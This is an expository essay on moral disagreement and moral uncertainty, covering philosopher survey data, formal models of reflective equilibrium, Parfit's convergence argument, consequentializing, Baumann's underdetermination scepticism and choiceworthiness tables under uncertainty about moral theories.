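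Views on abortion seem to correlate more strongly with religion than with moral theory. Bourget and Chalmers found a correlation of −0.65 between believing in God and calling abortion permissible, on a scale from −1 to 1. None of the three moral theories appears among the views most strongly correlated with that answer.

In the footbridge case, people's verdicts are more closely related to their theories, but someone's theory is still an unreliable guide to their verdict. Consequentialists were more likely to push the man, with a correlation of 0.42. But 532 people endorsed consequentialism, alone or with another view, and only 382 people in total chose to push, so at least 150 of the 532 did not choose the option that saves more lives. They may hold a two-level theory, combine consequentialism with another view, or trust their reaction to the case more than their theory.

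The three-way split over eating animals is harder to interpret because the dispute is partly about facts. In the same survey, 89% thought that some cats are conscious, 65% that some fish are, and 35% that some flies are.

None of the 100 questions in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* is about population ethics. This omission is unfortunate because the impossibility theorems show that conflict is unavoidable there, and agreement may well be lower than on abortion.

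Some of the verdicts also depend on the order of the questions, so a single percentage can make them look firmer than they are. Among people who would not push the man, 84% of those who saw the trolley question first would switch the trolley, compared with 67% of those who saw the footbridge question first (again leaving out "other" answers). But order effects this strong seem to be rare. Bourget and Chalmers checked 9,900 combinations of questions and found only one other clear candidate, which may be a fluke.

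### What a headcount can show

Bourget and Chalmers do not offer their survey as a guide to truth. A view's popularity would be evidence for it if philosophers tended to converge on the truth, but they do not assume that philosophers do. Among normative ethicists, 49% favoured deontology, compared with 37% of other philosophers. Specialists' views are no easier to rely on, though, because people may choose a specialism based on what they already believe. For instance, 78% of philosophers of religion believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers, and the belief may often have come first.

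The respondents were not a random sample either. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology took part at about one and a half times the rate expected from their numbers, and women at about three quarters of the expected rate. Correcting for specialism and gender changes the figures for the three moral theories only slightly, by little more than two percentage points.

The survey supports the narrower claim that all three families survive, because hundreds of professional philosophers, who presumably know the main objections, hold some version of each. A lack of supporters would be weaker evidence that a theory has been eliminated, since the theory might merely be unfashionable. The survey doesn't settle whether anyone should use these shares as credences.

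### Modelling reflective equilibrium

Philosophers may still disagree only because they have not finished thinking, and they might agree once each of them had brought principles and judgements into reflective equilibrium. John Rawls named the method, though Nelson Goodman had described the idea earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls was responding to the worry that our raw judgements reflect accidents of history and personality. He asked whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium but refused to speculate.

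Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. It starts with a list of sentences about some topic and the logical relations between them. A simulated person accepts some of the sentences, which are their commitments, and adopts a theory, which is a set of principles from the same list. The model scores the combination on three desiderata:

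- Account is how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. The score falls if the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the person does not accept.
- Systematicity is how much follows from how few principles.
- Faithfulness is how well the person has kept to their original commitments. Adding new ones costs nothing.

The total score is a weighted average of the three:

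Score = (weight of account × account) + (weight of systematicity × systematicity) + (weight of faithfulness × faithfulness)

The person finds the theory that scores best with their current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The ideal result, a full equilibrium, has the highest score available from the person's starting point, and its theory implies all the person's commitments and nothing else.

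Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the process with four sentences, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. A judge may not have an innocent person executed on a false charge, even to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. A bystander may switch the trolley so that one worker dies and five live.
3. A bystander may not push a man off a bridge to save the five workers.
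4. If saving five people requires killing someone, one must let the five die.

Suppose someone starts by accepting the first three sentences. The fourth implies the first and third but contradicts the second, which is the person's judgement about the switch. That conflict is its only serious problem as a theory, and it is very systematic, since this single principle settles all four questions. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, dropping the judgement carries only a small penalty. The person ends up in full equilibrium, holding the fourth sentence as their theory and believing that the bystander may not switch the trolley.

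Only 13% of the philosophers in the survey said that one should not switch it. They might reasonably reply that the person gave up the wrong thing. Freivogel notes that adopting a different theory could also resolve the conflict, and could lead to a different equilibrium.

### Where different starting points lead

Freivogel's main experiments used random networks of arguments about seven sentences with no particular content. Each of the 13,000 networks had two random starting positions, which made 26,000 runs. Of these, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77%) reached only one.

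The others reached several equilibria because of ties. Beisbart and colleagues give an example in which someone accepts five sentences, and each of two rival principles implies three of them and contradicts one. The resulting equilibria are equally good, and a random choice determines which one the person reaches. So even one careful person with one set of starting judgements may be able to reach more than one equilibrium.

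Agreement between people was much rarer. In 2,444 pairs, each starting position led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only 648 of those pairs (27%).

Two people can hold different views without contradicting each other, for example if one has no opinion where the other does. Freivogel therefore also counted compatible pairs of views, which can be combined without contradiction. Their share rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Average similarity also rose, from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 means identical.

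Part of the rise in compatibility comes from removing contradictions within individual positions, which doesn't necessarily bring them closer to each other. The starting positions could contain contradictions, and an inconsistent position counts as incompatible with every other, while full equilibria are always consistent. Also, 17% of the pairs that began compatible ended up incompatible.

### Fewer views, but no settled questions

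A second experiment used 30 networks and tried every possible starting position, 2,186 for each network. In the median network, 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, with only 22 different end points among them. So in this model, people clearly could not use reflective equilibrium to justify as many views as they started with, though critics sometimes complain that they could. But in all 30 networks, every sentence appeared in at least one end point and its negation in another.

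These two findings bear on whether ruling theories out can guide action. The process removed most of the overall views but still left someone on each side of every question. This can happen because even two views leave every question open if they disagree about everything. A thousand surviving theories would still give clear guidance about an act if they all forbade it.

The result does not prove that real moral questions are hopeless. A sentence counts as contested even if 21 of the 22 end points agree about it. The experiment also includes starting positions that hardly anyone would hold, whereas real people start with much in common, such as the conviction that slavery is wrong. The problem almost vanished with a single starting position, where only 8 of 30,879 runs led to a set of end points that covered every sentence and its negation.

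How far people converge also depends on the weights, as these three of Freivogel's settings show.

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Pairs reaching the same single result | Compatible pairs, start to end | Median number of end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% to 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 (main runs) | 27% | 7% to 31% | 22 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% to 23% | 55 |

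People who put more weight on systematicity agree more often, but philosophers disagree about how much weight it deserves. Utilitarians will often accept a shocking verdict to keep a simple principle, while Ross accepted a list of duties to keep ordinary judgements. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method should fix the weights or each person may choose their own. If people may choose, the dispute between utilitarians and Ross could reappear as a dispute about weights. Under every setting in the table, every sentence and its negation still appeared among the end points.

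### Cases that arrive one at a time

Real people do not start with every relevant case in front of them. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which cases arrive one at a time, as new thought experiments do. Each case has five yes-or-no features, which makes 32 possible cases. A person's rule consists of a paradigm case and a tolerance, which is how far other cases may differ from the paradigm. Some cases come with an intuition to accept or reject them. If the intuition conflicts with the rule, the person can change the paradigm, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition, or put the case off.

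Suppose two people start with the same rule, which accepts any case that shares at least four of the five features with the paradigm. Both then meet a case that shares only three but feel that they should accept it. One lowers the requirement to three shared features. The other still requires four but changes one feature of the paradigm to match the new case. Both rules now accept that case, but the first accepts 16 of the 32 possible cases and the second only 6. The two people therefore disagree about ten cases, even though they started with the same rule and had the same intuition.

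When ten people started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Random choice would produce roughly the same result. The model allows 128 equilibria, excluding the two trivial ones in which a person accepts everything or nothing. If ten people each picked one of the 128 at random, they would pick about 9.7 different ones on average.

Starting everyone with the same rule helped, but people still drifted apart. They drifted further when they had more intuitions, because each conflict between an intuition and a rule gave them another chance to choose a different repair. The group came close to a shared equilibrium mainly when its members also considered the cases in the same order, had the same habits for resolving conflicts, agreed on which features mattered most and had the same number of intuitions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider that combination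 very unlikely in real life. They also checked for partial agreement, but more often than not the final rules did not overlap substantially.

They deliberately made it easy for each person to reach an equilibrium, for example by giving everyone just one rule and never having them reopen a verdict. They argue that real people, whose task is harder, should not be expected to do better. This is plausible for one person's chance of reaching any equilibrium, but less so for agreement between people, because someone who could reopen old verdicts might undo some of the accidents that led them to disagree with others.

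### How far the simulations carry over

In both models the simulated people never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that communication would bring agreement much faster, and they mention judges who follow precedent and teachers who tell students which analysis most philosophers accept. If real communities converge this way, the 82% in the survey who think early abortion is permissible may have influenced one another or had the same teachers, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

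Seven sentences is also a very small number. Freivogel mentions a detailed application of reflective equilibrium to a precautionary principle that involved well over a hundred elements. Each can be accepted, rejected or left open, so there are more than 3 to the power of 100 possible positions, far too many for a computer to search. The main results also leave out the runs that reached no full equilibrium, which were nearly half of the total.

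*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024) tested four versions of Beisbart, Betz and Brun's model over a broad range of settings. The results depended so heavily on the set-up that the paper draws no general conclusion about how well the versions perform. The 27% and the 31% therefore shouldn't be read as estimates of how often real moral thinkers would agree. The point about the 22 end points is safer, because it rests on the simple logical fact that a short list of views can still contain both answers to every question.

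People with different overall views may also agree on the part that matters for a decision. Rawls hoped for something like this in politics. In what he called an overlapping consensus, citizens with incompatible moral doctrines would all accept the same conception of justice, each for their own reasons. Lohse simulated how such doctrines might connect to a shared conception, and the results fit Rawls's own demanding assumption about the connections needed. Lohse treats the results as a benchmark, not a final answer, because the set-up is so idealised.

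## Separating survivors that differ only in their explanations

Some moral philosophers have gone further than Rawls and argued that whole moral theories, which textbooks present as rivals, agree about every act. If they are right, some of the disagreement that survives elimination makes no difference to what anyone should do.

*The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* gives the example of two consequentialists who may divide a sum of money in exactly the same way for different reasons. One thinks equality is valuable in itself. The other thinks that only the total amount of good matters, but that a benefit adds much less to the total when it goes to someone who is already well off.

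Franz Dietrich and Christian List described this possibility formally in 2017. Baumann (2022) explains in *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge* that they separate a theory's verdicts about how to act from its reasons for those verdicts.

### Parfit's argument that three theories agree

Parfit offered the most ambitious case for such a match in *On What Matters* (2011). He first looked for the best version of each of three theories, and was willing to depart from what their founders wrote.

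- His Kantian theory tells people to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.
- His rule consequentialism tells them to follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
- His contractualism tells them to follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

The argument, which Baumann (2018) summarises in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, runs roughly as follows:

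1. Some principles would make things go best, from an impartial point of view, if everyone accepted them.
2. Everyone has reasons to want things to go best in this sense, and nobody has other reasons that decisively outweigh these.
3. So everyone could rationally will that everyone accept those principles.
4. They are also the only principles that everyone could rationally will, so the Kantian theory and rule consequentialism select the same ones.
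5. Nobody could reasonably reject these principles either, or so Parfit thinks highly likely. If so, contractualism selects them too.
6. A theory's verdicts follow from its principles, so all three theories give the same verdict on every act.

The second step has attracted the most criticism, from Michael Otsuka and Kieran Setiya among others. Suppose the best principles require rescuers to save five strangers before one child. The child's mother has an impartial reason to want everyone to accept those principles, and a very strong personal reason to want her child to live. Parfit only has to show that she could rationally put the strangers first, not that she must. But if her personal reason decisively outweighs the impartial one, she could not rationally will that everyone accept the principles, and the Kantian theory and rule consequentialism no longer support the same ones.

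Even if the argument works, it covers only one version of each theory. Parfit left out virtue ethics and only partly reconciled act consequentialism, which judges each act directly by its results. He regarded his Kantian formula as contractualist, which makes its agreement with contractualism less surprising. Philosophers from all three traditions have complained that he misrepresented their view. Because he did not set out the shared principles in detail, someone could accept the argument and still not know what the three theories require.

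### Copying a rival's verdicts

Other philosophers, known as consequentializers, claim that for any plausible moral theory, they can construct a consequentialist theory that requires the same acts. They redescribe each of the rival theory's requirements as a judgement about how good or bad outcomes are, then assign values to outcomes so that the right act according to the rival theory has the best outcome.

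Suppose two other people are about to break promises as important as Malory's promise to take Chris shopping, and Malory can prevent this only by breaking that promise. Many deontologists would say that Malory must keep the promise anyway. A consequentialist who counts every broken promise as equally bad has to disagree, because one broken promise is better than two.

The consequentializer therefore makes an outcome's value depend on who is choosing. Relative to Malory, a promise Malory breaks counts as −3 and a promise anyone else breaks as −1.

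| What Malory does | Result | Value if all broken promises count equally | Value relative to Malory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise | Two other people break theirs | −2 | −2 |
| Breaks the promise | Only Malory breaks one | −1 | −3 |

On the new values, keeping the promise has the better outcome, so the consequentialist now agrees with the deontologist. The values are different for the other two people, since each must count their own broken promise as −3 and Malory's as −1.

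These values don't match a stricter deontological rule. On them, Malory should still break the promise to prevent four broken promises by other people, because −3 is better than −4. To copy an absolute ban, the consequentializer has to rank every outcome in which Malory breaks a promise below every outcome in which Malory breaks none. The values also don't match a rule that forbids Malory from breaking one promise now to avoid breaking two later. Those outcomes are worth −3 and −6, so Malory should break the first promise. To copy this rule, the consequentializer has to give extra weight to what Malory does now.

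Christopher Woodard, quoted in *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, objects that values which depend so heavily on who acts and when are very hard to believe taken by themselves. Mark Schroeder has a related objection. Consequentialism is attractive largely because it seems that it could never be wrong to do what is best, but that thought uses "best" in the ordinary sense, and Schroeder says he doesn't understand what "good relative to Malory" means. Jamie Dreier replies that chess players use such a notion all the time. A strong move is good relative to the player who makes it but not to the opponent, and it need not make the player's life any better. This shows that the notion makes sense, but it is less clear that a theory built on it keeps the appeal of the original idea.

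Paul Hurley complains that the ranking of outcomes is redundant, because the rival theory determines which acts are right and the consequentializer then chooses values to match. Douglas Portmore answers that someone could reach the same values without copying the rival theory, by bringing their judgements about outcomes and about right acts into reflective equilibrium. That is possible, but nobody seems likely to arrive at −3 for Malory's broken promises without first thinking that Malory should keep them.

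In the reverse recipe, called deontologizing, a deontologist copies the verdicts of a consequentialist theory and presents them as duties. The result is at first only a long list of instructions for particular cases. The deontologist then shortens the list with more general principles, such as Ross's duties or the doctrine of double effect, which forbids some harms as a means but allows them as side effects. If both recipes work, every remotely plausible theory has a counterpart in the opposing camp with the same verdicts.

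Campbell Brown concluded from the first recipe that a consequentialism able to match every rival's verdicts is empty. Baumann answers that this follows only if verdicts are all that matter in a moral theory, since a consequentialist still makes a distinctive claim about *why* acts are right. Both points seem correct, but Brown's matters more to someone who wants to know what to do, because if consequentialism can match any verdicts, calling a theory "consequentialist" tells them nothing about its own.

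*Looking Back and Ahead* suggests that theories with such different starting points came to agree because their defenders revised them to answer one another's counterexamples. Mill, for instance, added higher and lower pleasures to Bentham's utilitarianism, and G. E. Moore added goods other than pleasure. Ross moved in the other direction when he allowed that a terrible result can justify breaking a promise. The wide use of reflective equilibrium may also have helped, since everyone who uses it tries to fit their theory to some of the same ordinary judgements. The chapter offers these explanations as little more than guesses. In Freivogel's simulations, pairs of people who used reflective equilibrium usually did not reach the same view, which is another reason for caution.

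### Baumann's comparison with science

Dreier instead thinks the matching theories may be the same theory in two notations, in which case there is nothing left to disagree about. Quine made a similar point about physics. If someone swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a textbook, the new book would seem to contradict the old one, but the two would differ only in wording.

Baumann, in *Skeptical Repercussions*, replies that this works for electrons because nobody understands what an electron is apart from the theory. People have some idea of what a good outcome is before they adopt a moral theory. A deontologist who refuses to break a promise will normally deny that they are promoting the best outcome, and they are not confused about what the words mean. The reply is persuasive for ordinary goodness, but Dreier's suggestion has more force against a consequentializer who relies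 on a technical notion of goodness relative to a person.

Baumann therefore treats the disagreement as real and compares it with a problem in science. In Copernicus's time, the available observations did not decide between his theory and Ptolemy's, although the two could not both be true. Dietrich and List had noted that verdicts may likewise fail to decide between moral theories that share them. *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* (Baumann 2025) is a book-length study of the comparison.

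Baumann uses "underdetermination" narrowly, for incompatible theories that account equally well for the same judgements about cases. He sets aside the claims that non-moral facts can't settle moral questions and that moral theories are too vague to settle particular cases. His definition also excludes many of the conflicts between theories that survive elimination. It doesn't cover the conflict between a utilitarian who would kill the surgeon's healthy patient and a Kantian who would not, even if no argument can ever decide between them.

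### The sceptical argument and the replies to it

Parfit thought that agreement between the best theories was good news for people who believe in moral truth. Baumann thinks it creates a new difficulty for them. He adapts an argument from the philosophy of science:

1. Even our best moral theories have rivals that give the same verdicts.
2. Some of those rivals are equally believable.
3. Someone who faces two equally believable rivals should not believe either.
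4. So we should not believe even our best moral theories.

Baumann thinks the first premise is easy to establish, at least if the rivals can be as artificial as one likes. The second is harder, because scientists choose between theories that fit the same data by asking which is simpler or less contrived, and moral philosophers could do the same. Defenders of the argument can reply in either of two ways, but not both. They can agree with Bas van Fraassen that simplicity has nothing to do with truth, however useful it may be. Or they can accept that such virtues count but argue that they may not settle the matter, because each theory has some that the other lacks. For example, consequentialists can say that doing what is best is never wrong, while deontologists can say that they explain the ban on killing by the victim's dignity, without having to claim that a killer should regard their own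 killings as far worse than anyone else's.

Baumann prefers the modest reply. A sceptic about science needs rivals to theories in physics, chemistry, biology and other fields, whereas one moral theory is supposed to cover all of morality. The moral sceptic therefore needs only one rival that is as believable as the best theory. But neither way of finding matching theories clearly provides such a rival. The recipe easily produces a match, but the copy may look contrived, as the values in Malory's case do. Parfit's three theories are more believable, but they match only if his disputed claim about reasons is true. Baumann accepts that he can't be sure his argument works, since nobody has established which moral theory is best.

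An opponent can also reject the third premise and hold that one of the theories is true even if nobody can ever find out which. Baumann replies with an argument he takes from the philosopher Crispin Wright. The number of stars is either even or odd, whether or not anyone can count them, but distance and poor instruments explain why we can't. There is no similar explanation for permanent ignorance about what makes an ordinary broken promise wrong. This argument makes such ignorance puzzling but does not show that it is impossible.

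Some philosophers add that people should make up their own minds about morality and not give way merely because others disagree. Baumann replies that this concern applies mainly to beliefs about what to do. Giving up a view about what ultimately explains wrongness hardly threatens people's independence if they keep all their beliefs about which acts are wrong.

Baumann distinguishes "withholding belief" from dividing one's credence. He considers it quite obvious that nobody should react to the dispute by becoming, say, 30% Kantian and 25% consequentialist. He gives little argument for this, and it is hard to accept when theories give conflicting verdicts, because a person who has to choose needs some way to account for which theory is more likely to be true. When the verdicts match, splitting credence and suspending belief lead to the same act.

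### Whether agreement supports the verdicts

The most natural response to the sceptical argument is to accept it but keep the verdicts that the theories share. If all the best theories forbid an act, it seems safe to conclude that the act is wrong. Baumann objects that at most one of the theories can be true and that support from a false theory should not make anyone more confident, so agreement among three theories does not triple the support for a verdict.

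He is right about that, but agreement can help in another way. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 in a Kantian theory, 0.3 in rule consequentialism and 0.2 in contractualism, and keeps 0.1 for theories nobody has described. If only the Kantian theory clearly forbids an act, their credence that it is wrong might be as low as 0.4. If all three forbid it, that credence is at least 0.9, because the act is wrong whichever of the three is true. This holds even if none of the theories is evidence for another.

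The calculation is weaker if philosophers adjusted all three theories to fit the judgement that the act is wrong, because the theories' agreement is then not independent evidence for that judgement. Parfit refined his theories in response to particular cases, so this concern applies to them. Agreement about a case that nobody considered while building the theories would be stronger evidence.

In *A New Position in Metaethics*, Baumann explores keeping the verdicts while suspending belief in the explanations. He calls this position constructive deonticism, after van Fraassen's view that accepting a scientific theory involves believing only what it implies about observable things. A constructive deonticist may use whichever theory suits the task without implying that it is true. Baumann borrows an example from Jussi Suikkanen, who would use consequentialism to think about climate policy, because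 it handles risk and large numbers well, and contractualism for small matters such as broken promises.

Baumann is torn about the position. He worries that doubts about the explanations might spread to the verdicts. He also worries that explanations and verdicts may not be clearly distinct, since "lying is wrong because it treats people as mere means" could be just a more general verdict about treating people that way.

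He also doubts that believers in moral truth would be content with a theory of the form "acts are wrong either for the Kantian reason or for the consequentialist one". He compares it to telling a sixteenth-century astronomer that either the earth or the sun is at the centre. The astronomer would have good reason to be dissatisfied, but a navigator who needed only the positions of the planets would not, as long as both theories predicted the same ones. A person deciding how to act is in much the same situation as the navigator.

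### When the remaining disagreement is harmless

As with Malory's decision to go to Sam, a difference in explanation is harmless if every theory a person takes seriously gives the same verdict on the act in question, even if the theories disagree elsewhere. Someone adopting a policy needs the verdicts to match in every case the policy will cover.

Whether theories that agree now will also agree about new cases depends on why they agree. If Parfit's argument is correct, his theories share their principles, so they will agree about new cases too. A good consequentialist copy of another theory includes everything that theory treats as relevant, so it will also give the same verdicts. A deontologist who copies verdicts one at a time can't be sure of this, because the duties on the list may conflict in a way that nobody has ranked, or may not apply at all. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*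 mentions the treatment of a conscious artificial intelligence as the kind of question that could reveal the difference.

Two theories can agree in one case and disagree in a similar one. Suppose one theory assigns a value of −3 to Malory's breaking a promise and another assigns −10, while both assign −1 to each promise broken by someone else. Both theories forbid Malory to break a promise to prevent two other people from breaking theirs, so someone who had tested only that case might think that the theories always agree. But if Malory could prevent four such broken promises, the first theory would require breaking the promise and the second would forbid it. It is therefore safer to compare the theories' principles than to count the cases in which they have agreed.

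Two theories can agree on every verdict and still differ in how strongly they favour an act. If we multiply both values in the theory with −3 and −1 by ten, the new theory ranks every set of options in the same order, so its verdicts are the same in all possible cases. But keeping the promise to Chris was better by 1 in the original theory and is better by 10 in the new one. If those numbers measure the same thing in both theories, the stakes are much higher according to the new theory.

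The size of the margin has no effect while every theory under consideration favours keeping the promise. It can matter once a third theory favours breaking it and the person weighs theories by the strength of their reasons, because a margin of 10 might outweigh the opposing theory when a margin of 1 would not. Baumann similarly notes that theories which agree about right and wrong may still disagree about how good or bad things are. So someone who plans to weigh theories should not merge two of them just because their verdicts match.

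Explanations also matter when people have to justify themselves. If Chris asks why Malory turned up, "I promised you" is a better answer than "my broken promises are three times as bad, relative to me, as other people's". Stephen Emet similarly complains that consequentialized rules make the agent seem preoccupied with avoiding wrongdoing themselves, when the reason should concern the other person. Many deontologists would say that a consequentialist who keeps the promise has done the right thing for the wrong reason.

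That criticism doesn't show that Malory should have acted differently. An honest justification also doesn't always require a belief about the ultimate explanation. Baumann describes a human rights lawyer who argues in terms of rights that the law should protect some further need, but is unsure whether human rights really exist. He sees nothing wrong with this as long as the lawyer believes that the need deserves protection. Malory could likewise tell Chris that breaking the promise would have been wrong, and admit to being unsure what ultimately makes it wrong.

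An explanation matters more when other people will use it as a guide. A trainee who is told that promises matter because of their results may break one when breaking it seems to lead to better results, but might have kept it if told that people owe it to each other to keep their word. A teacher who isn't sure which explanation is correct would do better to teach the shared rule and say which cases it was meant for.

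## Setting out where the survivors disagree and how much credence each gets

When theories give conflicting verdicts, a person can set them out in a table, with a row for each option and a column for each theory. Each cell holds the option's choiceworthiness, which is how strongly the theory favours it. The person then needs a credence for each theory, but the table alone may show that some options are not worth considering.

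### Options that every theory ranks lower

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a dinner guest, Jane, who can choose foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks that animal welfare probably has no moral importance, but she isn't sure. She should choose the risotto, because it is morally better if animal welfare matters and just as good if it doesn't.

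The general principle, called dominance, is that one option is more appropriate than another if it is more choiceworthy on at least one theory in which the person has some credence, and equally choiceworthy on all the others. The appropriate option is the one a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would prefer. The foie gras is therefore an inappropriate choice for Jane even if animals don't matter. A weaker rule, that one may drop an option if some particular alternative is better on *every* theory, is even harder to dispute.

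Jane can use the dominance rule without exact credences or a way of comparing what is at stake on the two theories. But if she liked foie gras better, her pleasure would count slightly in its favour on the theory that animals don't matter, and she would have to weigh a small loss on one theory against a possibly large one on the other. Most people who eat meat enjoy it, so the rule rarely settles the question for them.

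An option also can't be ruled out just because every theory forbids it. In another of the book's cases, a doctor called Susan is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Her first option is right if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and her third is the reverse. Her second is slightly wrong either way. Both theories forbid the second option, but Susan can't drop it, because neither alternative is better on both theories. MacAskill and his co-authors think she should choose it, because either alternative might be extremely wrong.

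### Why theories part in unfamiliar cases

Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) explains why theories that usually agree can disagree violently in other cases. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, so we can call someone strong without saying which we mean. But the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip, so we have to choose a measure to name the strongest person. Measures of happiness diverge in the same way. Scandinavian countries come top when researchers ask people to rate their lives, and Latin American countries come top when researchers ask about positive emotions. Everyone still agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain. Two people could learn the word "happy" from clear cases like that, give the same answer to 99.9% of questions, and never notice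 that they mean slightly different things by it.

He thinks people learn morality from cases that don't determine how to judge new ones. Utilitarians, deontologists and religious believers all agree, for example, that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Red and Green Lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but then the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, at the opposite end of the map. He came to prefer this to a comparison with arm and grip strength, because people with the strongest arms still have a fairly strong grip. By contrast, a universe converted into nervous tissue feeling euphoria might be ideal for some utilitarians, but many religious believers would find it abominable.

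This helps explain why cases involving trillions of people are so troublesome. But theories can also conflict over ordinary things such as eating meat, on which philosophers in the survey split three ways. A better general rule is that theories conflict when features that usually go together are separated. For example, keeping a promise usually helps people, so a utilitarian and a deontologist will disagree mainly when it doesn't.

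Some kinds of decision separate such features especially often:

- **Future people.** A carbon tax makes people poorer now and improves the lives of people who do not exist yet. Theories disagree about how to weigh the two, and even more about whether it is good to create extra happy people.
- **Distant strangers.** With £20, someone could eat out or buy four bed nets that protect eight children from malaria for two years. Theories disagree about whether the meal is permissible. As Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, point out, they also disagree about which charities people should support.
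- **Animals.** If mistreating a pig is as bad as mistreating a person, buying factory-farmed meat supports something dreadful. If pigs don't matter, it may do some slight good by raising farm workers' wages.
- **Harm that prevents greater harm.** A theory that distinguishes doing harm from allowing it may forbid what a theory without the distinction requires.
- **Fair shares.** The option with the largest total benefit may leave the worst-off people with nothing, or break a commitment to them.

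### A health agency with three theories

Suppose a health agency has an emergency budget. It can treat as many people as possible (A), run a mixed programme (B), pay for a clinic it had promised to fund (C), or spend nothing. The director takes three theories seriously. On the total-benefit theory (T1), the best option is the one that does the most good overall. On the duty theory (T2), promises and other obligations matter most. On the worst-off-first theory (T3), the people in the worst condition have priority.

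| Option | T1, total benefit (credence 0.40) | T2, duty (credence 0.35) | T3, worst-off first (credence 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: treat the most people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B: mixed programme | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| C: promised clinic | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Spend nothing | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Spending nothing is worse than every other option on all three theories, so the director can drop it. The other three options have to stay, because A is best on T1, C on T2 and B on T3.

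The table assumes for now that all three theories share a common scale, so the gap of 10 between A and C on T1 matters as much morally as the gap of 10 between them on T2, where C is better. This is a strong assumption, but the director didn't need it to drop the last row. Multiplying every number in the T2 column by 100 would still leave spending nothing last in each column.

But whether the director can drop that row depends on which theories are in the table. Some libertarians think governments may not tax people to pay for other people's medical care, and they might prefer the agency to return the money. If the director gave this view a credence of even 0.01, spending nothing would no longer be worse on every theory. Almost every option has some possible theory that favours it, so in practice people can use the rule only with the theories they take seriously.

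### What the credences mean

MacAskill and his colleagues explain what someone should do once they have credences in moral theories, but they largely leave aside which credences to have. Some philosophers doubt that such numbers make sense. Utilitarianism isn't true some fraction of the time, the way a coin lands heads half the time. If it is true, it is presumably true necessarily, so its objective chance would be either 1 or 0.

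In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli accepts that people have degrees of confidence, such as 0.35, but thinks a guide to action needs more than a measure of confidence. A Nazi might have been very confident in Nazi morality, but it would be absurd to excuse him for that reason, because what seems to matter is how reasonable his confidence was.

Sepielli therefore prefers what he calls epistemic probabilities. Someone who says it will rain expresses a belief, but they are talking about the weather, not their own mind, and they may be wrong. Similarly, on his view, someone who says utilitarianism is 35% likely to be true expresses a degree of belief without reporting one, and they may be wrong even if they are sincere.

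He also shows how an argument can change a probability without settling the question. In the footbridge case, the doctrine of double effect is one reason to think it wrong to push the man, because the push would harm him as a means. If the doctrine is false, pushing him is more likely to be right, but not certain to be, because there may be another reason against it.

It remains unclear which facts a person should count as evidence. When estimating the chance that a coin will land heads, we leave out facts that nobody can know yet. If people can discover moral truths just by thinking, it is harder to say which ones to leave out. Sepielli suggests that some of these truths may be harder to reach than others, though he doesn't develop the idea. Mathematicians are in a similar position when they are fairly confident of an unproved conjecture, and their confidence can be reasonable.

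The director should probably avoid very high credences. MacAskill and colleagues cite experiments in which people who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time, and people who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong 13% of the time. Researchers could check the answers in those experiments, which nobody can do with moral theories. Changes of mind still provide an indirect check, since someone who is 99% confident in utilitarianism and becomes an egalitarian a year later was probably too confident.

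### Refuted theories keep some credence

A theory that has been eliminated by argument usually still counts in the calculation. An argument against a theory can only be as certain as its premises, so the theory can keep as much credence as we give to the possibility that a premise is false.

Suppose someone considering Thomson's surgeon argument is 98% sure that simple utilitarianism requires the killing and 95% sure that the killing would be wrong. If simple utilitarianism is true, at least one of those premises is false. The chance of that is at most 2% plus 5%, so this person can consistently keep a credence of up to 0.07 in simple utilitarianism while finding the argument against it very strong. Much of the credence that simple utilitarianism loses may go to two-level or rule utilitarianism, which might well favour the same option as T1 in the agency's case.

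Removing a theory completely means giving it zero credence. MacAskill and colleagues argue against doing this even to a theory they think is false, the absolutist view that lying is wrong no matter how many lives it would save. On the standard understanding, someone with zero credence in a theory is certain that no evidence could change their mind. But MacAskill and colleagues can easily imagine evidence that would change theirs. All their intellectual peers might come to accept absolutism after long reflection, or God might announce that it is true. A self-contradictory theory is different because no evidence could make it true, but people can still be mistaken about whether a theory contradicts itself.

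A theory with low credence usually has little effect on the decision. If a theory with credence 0.02 gives A a score of 10 and C a score of 0, it adds only 0.2 to the case for A over C. But a low-credence theory might determine the decision if the stakes are enormous according to that theory, a problem known as fanaticism.

If the director ignores every theory with a credence below, say, 0.05, whether a theory stays in the table can depend on how finely someone divides it. A theory with credence 0.08 stays as a single entry but disappears if the director lists it as two versions with 0.04 each.

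### Counting theories

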